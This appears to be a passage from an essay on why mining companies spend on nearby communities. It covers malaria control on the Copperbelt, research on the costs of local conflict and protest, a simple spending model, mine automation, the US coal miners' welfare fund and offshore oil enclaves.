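On the Copperbelt, who benefited from mosquito control depended partly on how far mosquitoes could fly. The Ross Institute first set the boundary for this work half a mile around the Roan mine and its housing. A test at another mine in 1937 showed that a mosquito had flown at least 2.8 miles in one night, and in the later 1930s Roan extended its work to three miles from the nearest home. People just inside the new boundary gained protection whether or not the mine needed their labor.

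Modern companies have differed in how far they extend malaria protection beyond their own workers. Some of the privatised Zambian mines sprayed only around the mine and the main workers' township, while Mopani covered the wider population because it recognised that malaria spreads between communities. James Mulenga, a former malaria control worker in Luanshya, complained in 2006 that the company there sprayed only its employees' houses. At the Ahafo gold mine in Ghana, the company gave each employee three bed nets and each neighbouring household two, according to *Malaria epidemiology in the Ahafo area of Ghana*. The Tenke Fungurume copper mine in the Democratic Republic of Congo has a much broader programme, which *School-based malaria prevalence* credits with protecting over 300,000 people.

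Once a company has trained staff and bought equipment for malaria control, extending the work to neighbouring communities may cost it little more. Jones, Tusting and colleagues (2020), in *The Role of the Private Sector in Supporting Malaria Control*, argue that the benefits of treating disease in the wider community usually exceed the extra cost. They also report that two of the privatised Copperbelt companies and a sugar producer gave technical help when Zambia restarted its national spraying programme in 2003. But companies tend to spend their own money near their sites. When AngloGold Ashanti took its methods to 16 districts across Ghana, some far from its mines, it used grants from an international health fund.

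Anglo American's HIV treatment programme had a narrower reach and was open only to employees, contractors and employees' dependants. Meyer-Rath and colleagues calculated that including family members reduced the savings, but that the programme still saved the company slightly more than it cost. They did not estimate how treating neighbours would affect the company's costs. A firm that funds health care only to secure its workforce will pay for neighbours' care when their illness spreads to its workers or when including them costs very little. That excludes most of what a clinic treats, such as broken legs and difficult births.

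### Welfare as a means of control

Some historians see company welfare as a way of governing workers as well as attracting them. Roan's beerhall kept miners' drinking where the company could watch it. The mine's police patrolled the housing, and malaria workers sometimes took them along when they expected trouble. Families who refused to have their homes sprayed risked eviction. Many miners welcomed the spraying, Schumaker found in interviews, but they resented having to cut down the maize around their houses. Officials thought the maize sheltered mosquitoes, but poor families needed it for food.

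A related view is that welfare was a response to unrest and colonial policy. In 1935 African miners went on strike across the Copperbelt, and six died in the violence at Roan. Management became more concerned with controlling its workers, and after more strikes later in the decade, officials in London began to treat labour disputes as a problem of "development and welfare". By ZCCM's time the union was strong enough to obtain benefits that the company didn't need to offer to recruit workers.

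All these readings tie welfare to the workforce, so they all predict less of it at an automated mine. They differ on which workers will get it. If the aim is to secure labour, spending should rise when workers are scarce, even if they are unorganised and do not strike. If the aim is control, or if a union is forcing the company to spend, spending should rise after strikes, even when replacements are plentiful. The best evidence would be a year-by-year record of each mine's welfare budget, vacancies and stoppages.

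The available dates give some support to both readings. Roan's malaria programme began during a shortage of workers, six years before the 1935 strike, which favours the labour reading. The free goods that Mondoka remembered favour the other reading, because they came after complaints about pay, when the industry had more workers than it could afford. Privatisation doesn't settle the matter, because it made workers easier to replace and weakened their union at the same time.

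The kind of benefit also suggests why a company provided it. No miner could afford to drain a marsh, so a company that wanted healthy workers had to do it. But a company that only wanted recruits could pay higher wages and let them rent houses. Owning the houses gave a company the power to evict anyone who caused trouble. The new owners of the Copperbelt mines were willing to give up that power, perhaps because they had short contracts instead. A worker whose job ends in three months has good reason to stay out of trouble, and the company doesn't have to maintain a house for him.

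## Spending to prevent local opposition

Striking miners can stop a mine, and so can people who have never worked there. Most mines depend on a main road or railway, a power line and a water supply, and a small crowd can close any of these for a week. The company still pays wages, equipment hire and interest that week, and may have nothing to sell.

The ore is still in the ground after a stoppage, so the company mostly loses time. Suppose a company has spent $4 billion on a mine, and its investors could earn 10% a year elsewhere. Each week the finished mine stands idle costs them about $8 million in forgone returns, not including the cost of idle crews and machinery.

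The most widely cited figures on losses from local conflict come from Franks, Davis and colleagues (2014), in *Conflict translates environmental and social risk into business costs*. They interviewed 45 people, mainly from mining and oil companies. Several described losses of roughly $20 million a week at a large mining project costing $3 billion to $5 billion to build. The researchers compared this with the published accounts of a Latin American mine, where a nine-month construction delay added $750 million to costs, or just under $20 million a week.

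Smaller operations lose much less. One conflict shut down a few power lines and halted a whole operation, at a cost of $750,000 a day. A seven-day blockade of an energy project's supply route in the Middle East cost $20,000 a day, or $140,000 in total, which is less than a hundredth of a week's loss at the big mine.

Interviewees thought the greatest losses came from projects that companies had to give up. The developers of the Esquel project in Argentina wrote off $379 million in assets in 2006 and abandoned reserves they had expected to be worth $1.33 billion. Conflict also takes up managers' time. One company assumed that a site manager would spend 5% of the working week on such risks, but in one Asia-Pacific country the actual figure was 35% to 50%.

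Franks and colleagues also studied 50 conflicts between mining companies and communities. Protesters blockaded the project in 25 of them, someone died in 21, and 15 led to the suspension or abandonment of the project. The researchers chose conflicts that had already dragged on or escalated, so the sample excludes any company that paid its neighbours early and never had trouble. The study is therefore good evidence that conflict can be very expensive, but it can't show how often mines face conflicts or blockades, or whether community spending would have prevented them.

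The interviews may overstate the cost of conflict, because community relations staff can ask for bigger budgets if conflict looks expensive. Several interviewees said these staff should learn to argue in terms of cost. But the Latin American accounts support the $20 million figure, and the interviewees included finance and legal professionals.

### When neighbours have the most leverage

Conflicts were most likely to stop a project early, while the company was still studying whether the mine would be profitable or was building it. Franks and colleagues give several reasons. A small project is easier to contest than a large one. The company would lose less by leaving, because it hasn't yet spent much on shafts, roads and plant. It can still change the plans without tearing anything down. The government isn't yet collecting royalties, so it has less reason to defend the project.

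The Quellaveco copper project in southern Peru shows how much neighbours can win at this stage. Highland farmers feared losing their water, commercial growers downstream worried about irrigation, and many people objected to permanently diverting the region's main river. Their protests halted investment. After long talks, Anglo American agreed to take water from other sources and to restore the river when mining ended. The redesign raised the project's estimated cost from $3.3 billion to $5 billion. The extra $1.7 billion is about 13 times what the company spent on community investment worldwide in 2025.

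Neighbours also gain bargaining power once a company has sunk its capital. Suppose a mine will cost $4 billion to build and will then earn $5 billion after running costs, both in today's money. Before construction, the company stands to gain $1 billion, so it will drop the project if meeting its neighbours' demands would cost more than that. After construction, it can't recover the $4 billion, so it would rather meet demands of up to $5 billion than close the mine. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

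The neighbours are unlikely to get anywhere near $5 billion, because by then the government has its own reasons to keep the mine open. But the example shows why early and late protests tend to win different things. Franks and colleagues found that early conflict more often led a company to withdraw or fundamentally redesign the project, while later conflict more often led it to adjust the design or add social projects, which compensate people for damage without reducing it. Some community investment probably came after people had lost the chance to change the mine.

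Vedanta, an Indian mining group, made the serious mistake of investing in a $1 billion refinery at Lanjigarh, in eastern India, before it had consent for the planned mine nearby that was meant to supply its bauxite. In 2010, after prolonged protests over Indigenous rights, land and the environment, the government revoked the mine's environmental permits. In 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that the mine could go ahead only if the local village councils supported it, and all 12 rejected it. The refinery had to get its ore from elsewhere and shut down at times.

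If prevention works best early, companies should spend most on their neighbours before construction begins, but many apparently don't. Community relations staff told researchers that they could get money quickly during a crisis, but that their influence faded afterwards. Companies that behave like this are paying to end conflicts more than to prevent them, so their spending will depend on the most recent blockade rather than the risk of another.

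### What local support is worth to investors

*Spinning Gold* (Henisz, Dorobantu and Nartey, 2014) uses share prices to study what local acceptance is worth to an ordinary mine, which interviews about the worst conflicts can't show. A company that owns one gold mine should be worth about as much as the profit it can make from the gold. If investors doubt that the mine will open on time, or at all, they will pay less for the company's shares. The gap between that potential profit and the company's market value measures their doubts.

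The study covered 26 gold mines from 1993 to 2008. The mines were owned by 19 companies listed in Toronto and were all outside the United States, Canada and Australia. The researchers and their assistants read media reports about the mines and coded more than 50,000 events by who did what to whom. They scored each event from −10 for extreme conflict to +10 for close cooperation. About half of the events involved the mining company, and the researchers used these to calculate a quarterly score for each mine, giving more weight to recent events.

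When the researchers left these scores out, they found that investors valued the companies at 72% less than their gold was worth. Including the scores reduced the unexplained discount to between 13% and 37%. Conflict therefore explained much of what had looked like excessive caution by investors. An executive at one of the companies told Henisz and colleagues that two mines with the same gold, costs and selling price could differ tenfold in value, "because one has local support and the other doesn't".

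However, the range of 37% to 13% probably overstates the effect of local support. A 2011 draft of the study shows the steps behind a similar range. Investors paid about 28 cents for each dollar of gold. Adjusting for relations with stakeholders raised this to 52 cents. It rose to between 63 and 86 cents only after a further adjustment for political risk, measured by how easily the national government could change its policies.

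The study also measures support rather than spending. A mine may have friendly neighbours because its managers keep their promises, or because hardly anybody lives nearby, and neither costs much. Doubling the clinic budget might not change the score. The stakeholders included ministers, national campaigners and suppliers as well as villagers. In the draft, the results were similar whether the researchers counted only the company's business partners or left them out, so it is hard to say that investors cared about the villagers' opinion in particular.

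Henisz and colleagues checked whether a high share price came first and good relations followed, and found no sign of it. Competent management could still produce both. The study does establish that conflict and low valuations go together in a way the gold itself doesn't explain, so a company's owners have a reason to care about conflict.

The draft also rejects the labour explanation for these mines, reporting little evidence that miners accept lower wages from responsible companies or work harder for them. The study didn't test this, and the claim looks too strong for health spending at least, because malaria spraying saved thousands of shifts at the Obuasi gold mine.

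### Why protests rise with prices

During a blockade, the company loses income, and the protesters lose time and risk arrest. If both sides knew what the mine earned and how long each could hold out, they could agree at once on the payment that a blockade would eventually have won. Blockades still happen, which suggests that something prevents this agreement.

Christensen (2018), in *Concession Stands*, argues that protests happen because a mine's neighbours don't know how profitable it is. Even companies that could easily pay have a reason to say they can't. Suppose villagers demand a $5 million fund from each of two mines. One earns $2 million a week, so it would rather pay than lose more than two and a half weeks' work. The other earns $100,000 a week, so it could hold out for almost a year before losing as much as the fund would cost. Both say they can't afford the fund, and the villagers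 can find out which is telling the truth by blocking the road to each mine and waiting.

Christensen divided Africa into squares about five kilometres across to see where protests occurred. He compared squares where a mine began production with squares where none did, before and after the start. The yearly chance of a protest or riot roughly doubled once mining began, while rebel activity didn't increase. In 2012 the chance was 4.2% in squares with a mine, where the median population was under 600, compared with 3.7% in African cities of 10,000 to 100,000 people.

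These numbers provide some of the information missing from the study of 50 conflicts. A small settlement beside a mine is as likely to have a protest as a sizeable town. But only 4.2% of mining areas, or about one in 24, had a recorded protest in a given year. Reporters no doubt miss some small protests, and a company may well have several chances to settle a complaint before anybody blocks a road.

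Protests became more common when the price of the mineral rose. A price increase as large as gold's between 1997 and 2007 would roughly double the chance of a protest. Larger profits don't seem to explain this, because profits didn't rise in step with prices. Skilled workers and equipment became more expensive during the boom, and companies dug deeper for poorer ore. Gold companies' gross margins fell from 49% in 2010 to 29% in 2012, even though gold prices were rising. Villagers heard about the record prices on the news but not about the costs, so they asked for more than companies were willing to pay.

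If this is right, better information should prevent some protests, and Christensen found that it seemed to. The link between prices and protests was weaker where governments had adopted policies such as EITI, the scheme for publishing what mining and oil firms pay. Governments that join such a scheme may also be better at settling disputes, so the scheme might not explain the whole difference.

Christensen found little evidence that pollution, migration, inequality or corruption explained the pattern. In the 50 conflicts, however, the parties most often said they were fighting over the environment, especially water. The two findings may be compatible if the African data explain when people act rather than why they are angry. People can be angry about their river for years and block the road in the year when the price of gold makes a payment look likely.

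What a company should spend its money on depends on why stoppages happen. If they happen because people don't know how much profit the mines make, the company might prevent some of them by publishing each mine's accounts, which costs almost nothing. If they happen because people want clean water, publishing accounts or building a football pitch won't satisfy them.

The studies also seem to disagree about timing. Franks and colleagues found that projects were most vulnerable during exploration and construction, but Christensen found no increase in protests at those stages. Early protests may be less common than later ones but more likely to end a project.

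Either way, a boom gives companies more reason to spend on preventing protests, because protests become more frequent and each week of lost production costs more in sales. Community investment that rises with prices would fit this explanation, but it would also fit a budget tied to profits, like BHP's. We therefore can't tell from the timing alone whether a company was responding to its neighbours or applying a formula.

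### Who gets the money

A company that wants to keep a road open has to satisfy the people who can block it, and perhaps also those who can order it reopened. Steinberg (2019), in *Mines, Communities, and States*, builds a theory of African mining around this point. In the theory, the company, the local population and the government each try to predict what the others will do.

The company wants to keep its profits and will break its promises to the community unless someone makes it keep them. The local population can cost the company money by stopping work, and can also reduce the government's political support. The government wants revenue from the mine but may also need the region's loyalty. When it can't have both, it must either press the company to pay or send in the police. A company may therefore pay a village that has never protested, if it believes the village could organise and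 the government would take the village's side.

Steinberg tested the theory partly by making two comparisons. The first is between two coal companies in Mozambique's Tete province, which operate under the same national government. The second is between one company's mining operations in the Zambian part of the Copperbelt and those across the border in the Democratic Republic of Congo (DRC). The company treated people differently in the two countries, depending on how much trouble they could cause for it and for the state. This is evidence against the idea that a company's values determine how it treats its neighbours, since its values should be much the same in both countries.

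Differences between firms may matter more in the Mozambican pair. Worger (2022), reviewing Jessica Steinberg's *Mines, Communities, and States*, notes that Rio Tinto accommodated local communities' concerns in Mozambique while some of its competitors tried to resist them.

Rio Tinto had also seen a resettlement by the Brazilian company Vale go wrong. The South African Institute of International Affairs (SAIIA, 2013) describes how Vale moved families in Tete to a new settlement called Cateme. The houses had no foundations, and their walls began to crack after a few months. Some of the water pumps didn't work. On 10 January 2012 the residents blocked the coal railway, and Vale had to pay for repairs while people lived in tents.

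Rio Tinto had to move 470 families to a site 4.5 kilometres from Cateme. It consulted them more thoroughly than Vale had consulted the families it moved, supervised its contractors more closely and built better houses. Replacing people's homes is compensation rather than community investment, but local opposition puts pressure on firms to spend on both. The blockade of Vale's railway seems to have helped Rio Tinto's families get better houses, even though they took no part in it. Rio Tinto may have treated them better anyway, and two firms are too few to separate that explanation from the advantage of going second.

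Firms that spend to prevent local opposition may benefit only part of the community. Amengual (2018), in *Buying stability*, found that some multinational mining firms in Bolivia gave their neighbours better access to public services and economic opportunities, while others rewarded only a few people in return for support. *The Local Politics of Mining in Bolivia*, a summary of research on four mines there, describes two companies that built stable relationships with community organisations and invested in public goods, which the whole community could use. The other two set local factions against each other and directed benefits to allies who could mobilise against anyone threatening the mine.

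Paying a faction can attract a mining firm because it may cost less than providing services to everyone. Giving $3,000 a year to each of 100 well-connected families costs $300,000, while piped water for 1,000 households might cost ten times as much. If those families can break up a blockade, or outvote its organisers at a village meeting, paying them protects the mine as well as providing the water would.

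This tactic is harder to use where a single organisation speaks for the whole community. The company has no rival group to hire, and the organisation's promise is worth paying for because its members will probably keep the road open if it asks them to. Where several groups compete, a deal with one doesn't bind the others. Amengual therefore attributes the difference between firms to how local politics was organised, though two of the companies had made the existing divisions worse.

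The research included a survey of 2,200 households around the four mines. The mines that paid allies had narrower support, spread their benefits less evenly and contributed less to local development. With only four mines, other differences between the places could explain some of this. But the pattern is another reason not to judge a company by its total spending.

Paying factions may also lead to more opposition later. The families left out have a new grievance, and they have seen the company pay people who could cause or prevent a stoppage. If the company sets up a fund for the whole community the week after a blockade, people can likewise conclude that disruption gets them paid.

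### Force instead of payment

A company can also have the police clear protesters from a road. Pambazuka News' *Mozambique* (2017) reported that when residents gathered to protest in Tete, Vale called for the police to intervene. Officers opened fire and killed Hussene Antonio. Vale then supported his funeral ceremonies, and its head of operations later attended a community meeting.

Other companies have faced similar accusations. Pegg (2003), in *Globalization and Natural-Resource Conflicts*, wrote that oil companies in Burma, Colombia, Nigeria and Sudan had direct links to state violence against the communities around them. *Extractive Conflicts in the Developing World* describes Latin America as the most dangerous region for environmental activists, including people who oppose mines and oil wells.

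Using force against protesters can cost a company less than funding a clinic, because the state usually pays the police and the protesters suffer the injuries. Force hurts the government politically, which is why Steinberg's theory gives the government so much importance. A ruling party that needs a region's votes may tell the company to settle. If the people near the mine are few, poor and unlikely to vote for the party anyway, the government has more reason to protect its royalties than to push for a settlement.

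Force may not secure a mine for long. At Las Bambas, the blockades continued for years after the state of emergency. A killing can turn a dispute about jobs into one that no payment will settle, and it can bring in lawyers and foreign campaigners.

Where repression does work, it makes protest counts harder to interpret, because neighbours who don't protest may consent to the mine or may be afraid. Christensen found that protests didn't increase around mines that the host government partly owned. Perhaps governments buy into the most profitable mines, which can afford to keep people happy. Or perhaps people are afraid to protest against a mine when its owner also commands the police.

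A company's need for local consent protects communities only where people are free to refuse. A company that spends generously in a country with elections, courts and a free press may spend very little in one without them, even if the mines are identical and the villagers are just as unhappy.

### An illustrative model

A simple model can show how the threat of stoppages and the need for workers combine. Its numbers are invented, except for the cost of a lost week, which comes from the $20 million estimate above.

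Suppose a company spends *s* million dollars a year on the community. If it spent nothing, protests would stop work for 4 weeks a year. Spending reduces this to 4e^(−s/10) weeks, where e is about 2.718. The first $10 million cuts the stoppages from 4 weeks to about 1.5, and the next $10 million cuts them to about 0.5, so each extra dollar prevents less lost time than the one before. Each lost week costs the company *C* million dollars.

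The same spending also lowers the wage bill, as Friedman suggested. It saves the company $2,000 × (1 − e^(−s/10)) a year for each of its *N* local workers. The saving approaches $2,000 per worker as spending rises.

The company keeps spending until the last dollar saves exactly one dollar. Writing $2,000 as 0.002 million, this happens when

(4C + 0.002N) ÷ 10 × e^(−s/10) = 1

which gives

s = 10 × ln[(4C + 0.002N) ÷ 10]

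If the figure in square brackets is below 1, even the first dollar loses money and the company spends nothing.

At a mine with 25,000 local workers, where each lost week costs $20 million, stoppages put $80 million a year at stake and possible wage savings add $50 million. Dividing the total of 130 by 10 gives 13, whose natural logarithm is about 2.56, so the company spends $25.6 million a year. The table gives this result and four others. Its last column uses a different curve, explained below.

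| Local workers | Cost of a lost week | Yearly spending, original curve | Yearly spending, slower curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | $20m | $25.6m | $26.1m |
| 5,000 | $20m | $22.0m | $20.0m |
| 25,000 | no threat of stoppage | $16.1m | $12.4m |
| 5,000 | no threat of stoppage | 0 | 0 |
| 5,000 | $200m | $43.9m | $80.0m |

A company that fears stoppages by local residents keeps spending on the community even when it needs far fewer of them as workers. Under the threat of stoppages, replacing four-fifths of the workers with machines reduces community spending by only 14%, from $25.6 million to $22.0 million. Without that threat, the same change reduces spending from $16.1 million to zero.

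But the stoppages have to be expensive, because blocking a road gives people little leverage over a company that can wait without losing much. If a lost week cost only $1 million, spending would fall from $16.9 million to $3.4 million when the workforce shrank, roughly in proportion to the drop in workers.

The model also assumes the threat of protests stays the same when the jobs disappear, which may be wrong. If losing the jobs made people angrier, so that protests would stop an unprepared mine for six weeks a year instead of four, the company with 5,000 workers would spend $25.6 million, the same as it spent with 25,000. If the police instead halved the stoppages at no cost to the company, it would spend $16.1 million rather than $22.0 million.

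Some of these results depend on the assumed curve. With e^(−s/10), a tenfold rise in the cost of a lost week only doubles spending, from $22.0 million to $43.9 million, because the effect of each extra dollar falls quickly as spending rises. The last column of the table uses 1 ÷ (1 + s/10) instead. The first dollar has the same effect, but the effect of extra dollars falls more slowly, so the same tenfold rise quadruples spending, from $20 million to $80 million. Nobody has measured the real curve, so the model can't predict how much more a company will spend when stoppages become more costly.

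The drop to zero depends on how much the first dollar of community spending saves. With 5,000 workers and no threat, that dollar saves one dollar in wages under both curves, so the company has no reason to spend it. If community spending worked twice as fast, with s/5 in place of s/10 in the original curve, the company would spend about $3.5 million.

The assumption that the same dollar pleases both workers and neighbours matters more for automated mines. A childcare centre might please both, but family housing for staff does little for a farmer downstream, and a village fund does little for an engineer deciding whether to move to the town. Suppose the company needs two separate budgets, each following the original curve. With 25,000 workers and $20 million at stake each week, it spends $16.1 million to attract staff and $20.8 million to prevent blockades. With 5,000 workers, it spends nothing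 to attract staff and still spends $20.8 million to prevent blockades. Total spending falls by 44%, compared with 14% when the same dollar pleases both groups.

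## What happens when extraction needs few local workers

The spending model predicts that a company will keep paying its neighbours after machines replace its workers, as long as the neighbours can still stop production. Three kinds of extraction come close to testing this. Driverless mines need fewer workers, but people living nearby can still block the road or railway. American coal companies cut most of their mining jobs after 1950 while paying a fixed sum per ton towards miners' health care and pensions. Oil platforms off Africa's coast have hardly any local workers and no neighbours.

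### Driverless mines

Australia has gone furthest with mine automation. In May 2023 it had 975 of the nearly 1,600 driverless haul trucks working in surface mines worldwide, according to S&P Global (2023). Many of them carry iron ore in the Pilbara, a thinly populated region in the north-west. In 2011 the manufacturer Komatsu agreed to supply Rio Tinto's mines there with 150 driverless trucks. It delivered the 300th in 2024, according to AlCircle's *Rio Tinto welcomes 300th Komatsu autonomous haulage truck at Pilbara operations, WA*.

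*Evidence-Based Research on the Impact of New Technologies in the Mining Industry* (Younga, Tekinbas and colleagues, 2025) describes Rio Tinto's Gudai-Darri mine in the Pilbara, where the trucks, the trains and the carts that spray water on dusty ground have no drivers. A controller in Perth, almost 1,500 kilometres away, directs the trucks day and night, and a colleague in the next seat may be running a drill.

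If a truck running around the clock needs four drivers to cover the shifts, 300 driverless trucks replace about 1,200 jobs. But many Pilbara miners already flew in from Perth, so a good part of those wages never reached the towns near the mines. The Pilbara is therefore a weaker test than it seems of what happens when mines stop needing local workers, because its mines relied fairly little on them even before the first driverless truck arrived.

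Younga and colleagues, who wrote for a forum of more than 80 governments with an interest in mining, also collected job figures from five companies. The two that had only added sensors and software together created 19 jobs and cut 2. The two that had moved operators out of the cab, with each person driving one machine by remote control, together created 14 jobs and cut 29. The most automated company, where one operator ran three trucks, created 20 jobs and cut 36.

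People from nearby communities had held 35% of the lost jobs. About 70% of the new kinds of job were in computing and data, and few local people had the training for them. These are small numbers for an industry that can employ thousands of people at one site. They may also be incomplete, since some companies were reluctant to disclose job losses for fear of unrest.

### Where the money goes when the jobs do

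*Mining a Mirage* (Cosbey, Mann and colleagues, 2016) estimated the effects of much larger cuts, of 30%, 50% and 70%. The range came from two earlier forecasts, one that full automation would remove 30% to 40% of the workforce at a typical open-pit iron-ore mine, and another that it could remove up to 75% of the machine operators. The estimates used 2014 accounts from the same two firms whose local purchasing IISD compared, one with three mines in a rich country and the other with one mine in a lower-middle-income country.

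| | Three mines, rich country | One mine, lower-middle-income country |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 1,457 | 2,550 |
| Yearly payroll | $136m | $119m |
| Taxes, royalties and dividends to government | $21m | $95m |
| Fall in local purchases | 2% to 4% | 6% to 11% |
| Fall in contribution to GDP | 9% to 20% | 13% to 31% |
| Share of that fall due to lost wages | 86% | 92% |
| Fall in public revenue, with company taxes held constant | 25% to 58% | 6% to 15% |

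The contribution to GDP here is the sum of wages, local purchases and payments to government. Purchases fall only a little because a driverless mine still needs fuel, parts and contractors. Most of the drop is in housing, food and safety gear for the workers it no longer employs. The poorer country loses a larger share of the mine's contribution, even though its miners earned half as much, because the mine bought so little there that wages made up more of the total. The rich country loses more public revenue because it had relied on taxing miners' pay, while the poorer country mostly taxed the mine itself.

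The model doesn't estimate whether the companies would spend more or less on nearby communities. Cosbey and colleagues didn't expect automation to have much effect on spending for shared infrastructure, such as roads, so they left that spending out of the cuts they modelled. They also held company taxes constant, an assumption they called "surely wrong" because automation should raise profits.

If the machines cost nothing, halving the payroll at the mine in the poorer country would raise the company's profit by about $59 million a year. If the government took 30% of that, it would gain almost $18 million but lose about $6 million in income tax from the workers who had gone. The company would keep more than $41 million. Local people would get nothing to make up for the lost wages unless the government sent some of its $12 million net gain back to the area.

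A tax on the gains from automation might raise little after a few years. IISD's *New Tech, New Deal* (2021) points out that the first companies to automate may earn more, but that the machines become an ordinary cost of business once everyone has them. Some companies automate only to keep a declining deposit profitable.

Community investment is too small to replace the lost wages. Members of the International Council on Mining and Metals, an association of large mining companies, spent $1.6 billion on community programmes in 2025 and $45.5 billion on wages, according to Canadian Mining Journal's *Report highlights need for stable fiscal frameworks for mining sector*. At that ratio, the mine in the poorer country would have a community budget of about $4 million, and doubling it would replace only 7% of the lost wages. Even if the consent explanation is right about what companies do, people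 near an automated mine could still end up much poorer.

### Consent at an automated mine

Automation may shift some of the power to stop a mine from its workers to its neighbours. Cosbey and colleagues suggest that some companies may automate partly to bypass strong unions. But driverless trucks can raise a mine's output by 15% to 20%, so the company loses more sales in each week that neighbours stop the mine. The trucks' cameras can also detect a person and halt the truck, so in principle a few people walking into the pit could stop the fleet. The mine's railway and water supply remain as easy to disrupt as before.

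Companies seem to worry about local reactions. Younga and colleagues found that many mines were trying to save jobs, partly to keep earlier promises and partly to avoid conflict that could interrupt production. The companies they studied had all avoided layoffs by leaving vacancies unfilled, offering early retirement, retraining people or moving them to other sites. Keeping a worker the mine no longer needs is a way to pay for consent, although the company would record the cost as wages, not community investment.

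This protects people who already have jobs and could make trouble if they lost them. It does not protect their children, who might have expected to work at the mine. A new mine that opens with driverless trucks hires fewer people from the start, so nobody has to be retrained or retired. Its neighbours have the best chance of stopping the project while they are still deciding whether to accept it, so they may be able to ask for something other than jobs.

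IISD describes jobs and purchases as in some sense the "payment" for a mine's effects on the people and land around it, and says they matter much more locally than taxes. In Canadian Mining Journal's *How automation is altering the local benefits of mining*, Carolyn Burns and Jane Church, who advise on relations between mines and communities, expect royalties paid directly to communities and shares in the mine to take over some of the role of jobs. Both would give people an income that doesn't depend on how many people the mine employs, but they need a contract, because a company that can set the amount each year can also reduce it.

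Automation makes some benefits cheaper to provide. A driverless mine needs fast internet and sensors throughout the site. Extending the connection to a nearby school may cost little if engineers plan for it from the start. The mine could also give villagers downstream live readings of water quality or of the stability of the dam that holds back its waste. IISD recommends both. The readings would help people judge whether the mine was safe, but neither benefit would replace lost wages.

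The available spending figures don't show companies withdrawing support from nearby communities. BHP has invested in community infrastructure in Newman and Port Hedland, two Pilbara towns that serve its iron ore business, but it still has staff living in both, and good local services help to keep them there. Aboriginal landholders in the region also receive money under agreements that bind mining companies however many people they employ. Community spending by the International Council's members rose by 2.6% in 2025, but their employment also rose, by 2.1%, so the increase doesn't show what they would do with fewer workers.

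### American coal and the payment per ton

American coal lost far more jobs than any of these mines. It also shows that needing workers doesn't necessarily make companies generous. The industry depended on about 400,000 miners in the 1940s, yet Barbara Berney, a former employee of the miners' health fund, wrote in Southern Exposure in 1978 that their medical care had been dreadful. Companies chose the doctors and deducted money for them from miners' pay. A government survey found three-quarters of the coalfield hospitals inadequate.

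The miners got better care by stopping work. In 1946 a national strike led President Truman to seize the mines. John L. Lewis, president of the United Mine Workers of America, then got the government to agree to what the owners had refused the year before, that companies would pay five cents on every ton of coal into a welfare and retirement fund. The agreement called this a royalty, although it went to the miners' fund and not to the owner of the coal. The Heritage Foundation's *Government Intervention in Coal Mining Seven Decades Ago* notes that a separate medical fund relied at first on deductions from wages.

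By October 1952 the royalty had reached 40 cents. Southern Exposure describes how the fund's doctors searched the mountains for disabled miners and sent them to leading hospitals by plane and train. Of 1,113 who had been confined to bed, 1,041 became able to walk or use a wheelchair. The fund also backed clinics that treated other people in the coalfields, and it built ten hospitals in Kentucky, Virginia and West Virginia.

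Lewis supported mechanisation, and some mine owners accused him of using it against them. In *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965), a U.S. Supreme Court case, the partners in one coal company alleged that the union and the large operators had conspired to eliminate smaller firms by imposing the same terms on everyone, whether or not they could afford them. According to VanHofwegen's summary of the case, the union had also allegedly agreed to help finance the new machinery. These were one side's claims in a lawsuit, but the union and the large operators both had something to gain from such a bargain, since the operators would have fewer competitors and the remaining miners would have better pay and a richer fund.

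In another case, a lawyer told the U.S. Supreme Court that productivity had tripled between 1950 and 1964 and that nearly three-quarters of the miners had lost their jobs. If both figures were right, total output fell by a little less than a quarter. A fund that charged for each worker would have lost nearly three-quarters of its income, while one that charged for each ton would have lost less than a quarter, as long as the union's mines kept their share of the market. Under the per-ton charge, a mine that produced 3 million tons a year owed the fund $1.2 million whether it employed 2,000 miners or 700.

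The fund still had to cut its services.

| Date | Royalty per ton | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1946 | 5 cents | The agreement creates the fund |
| 1952 | 40 cents | The royalty reaches the level it will keep into the 1960s |
| 1955–56 | 40 cents | Ten hospitals open |
| 1960 | 40 cents | 35,000 miners who have been out of work for over a year lose their health cards in one day |
| 1962–63 | 40 cents | The fund gives up the hospitals, and miners whose employers are behind on payments lose their health benefits |
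| 1974 | 82 cents | A new contract splits the fund into four trusts |
| 1977 | no figure | Families must pay part of their medical bills |
| 1978 | no figure | Companies may insure their own workers privately |

The dates and royalties come from Southern Exposure and from West Virginia University's *United Mine Workers of America, Health and Retirement Funds, Records*.

One reason for the cuts was that coal production declined while the royalty stayed at 40 cents. Another was that retired miners, widows and men with crushed backs still needed the fund after machines took over the digging. At the hospitals, fewer patients belonged to the fund as mining families lost their eligibility or left, but the fund had to keep paying for wards that increasingly served other people.

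Companies could also avoid the royalty by staying outside the union. Some non-union operators paid their workers the same amount in cash and warned them that joining would mean supporting 80,000 retired miners. In 1964, the union tried to close one gap with a new clause. Companies that bought coal on which nobody had paid the 40-cent royalty had to pay 80 cents themselves, according to the D.C. Circuit's *International Union, United Mine Workers of America*.

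Bad management made matters worse. Under Lewis's successor, Tony Boyle, the fund left at least $14 million, and perhaps as much as $75 million, in accounts that earned no interest at a bank the union controlled. Berney believed that the coal companies had engineered the final crisis to weaken the union, but she also listed other causes for the shortfall in the 1970s, including strikes, floods, a harsh winter and new mines that the companies never opened.

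The hospitals survived, unlike the clinics that Copperbelt mines handed to local authorities that had no money to run them. A Presbyterian mission board bought all ten hospitals for $8 million, nearly all of it from the federal government. Public money for poor patients then helped keep them open. Whether a community keeps its hospital after a company or union leaves may depend more on what the state can afford than on how many jobs the mine has lost.

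Lewis had noticed early on that the fund's main weakness was renewal. The companies couldn't stop paying during a contract, but they could refuse to continue the fund when it ended. Because the companies paid by the ton, mechanisation didn't reduce the fund's income. But the miners' power to renew or improve the deal still came from their ability to halt production, which shrank as their numbers fell. In 1977 the companies refused to prevent benefit cuts by moving money between the trusts. About 90,000 miners went on strike for ten weeks, but the next contract let each company replace the fund's health cover with private insurance.

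A payment on output also offers no protection when output collapses. During a later slump, contributions to the main pension fund fell by two-thirds in a year, according to ISHN's *retired miners risk losing health care pensions*. Still, the system has lasted a long time. The union's *Pensions & Retiree Health Care* reports that just under 100,000 people still get pensions and medical care from its funds.

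### Oil platforms with no neighbours

In *Seeing Like an Oil Company* (2005), Ferguson uses Angola as the clearest case of an enclave. The country produced about a million barrels of oil a day, almost all offshore. The industry imported nearly all its equipment and hired very few Angolans. Foreign crews on short contracts lived in a walled compound in Cabinda that was still surrounded by land mines from the civil war. They travelled to and from the airport by helicopter so that they never had to pass through the town.

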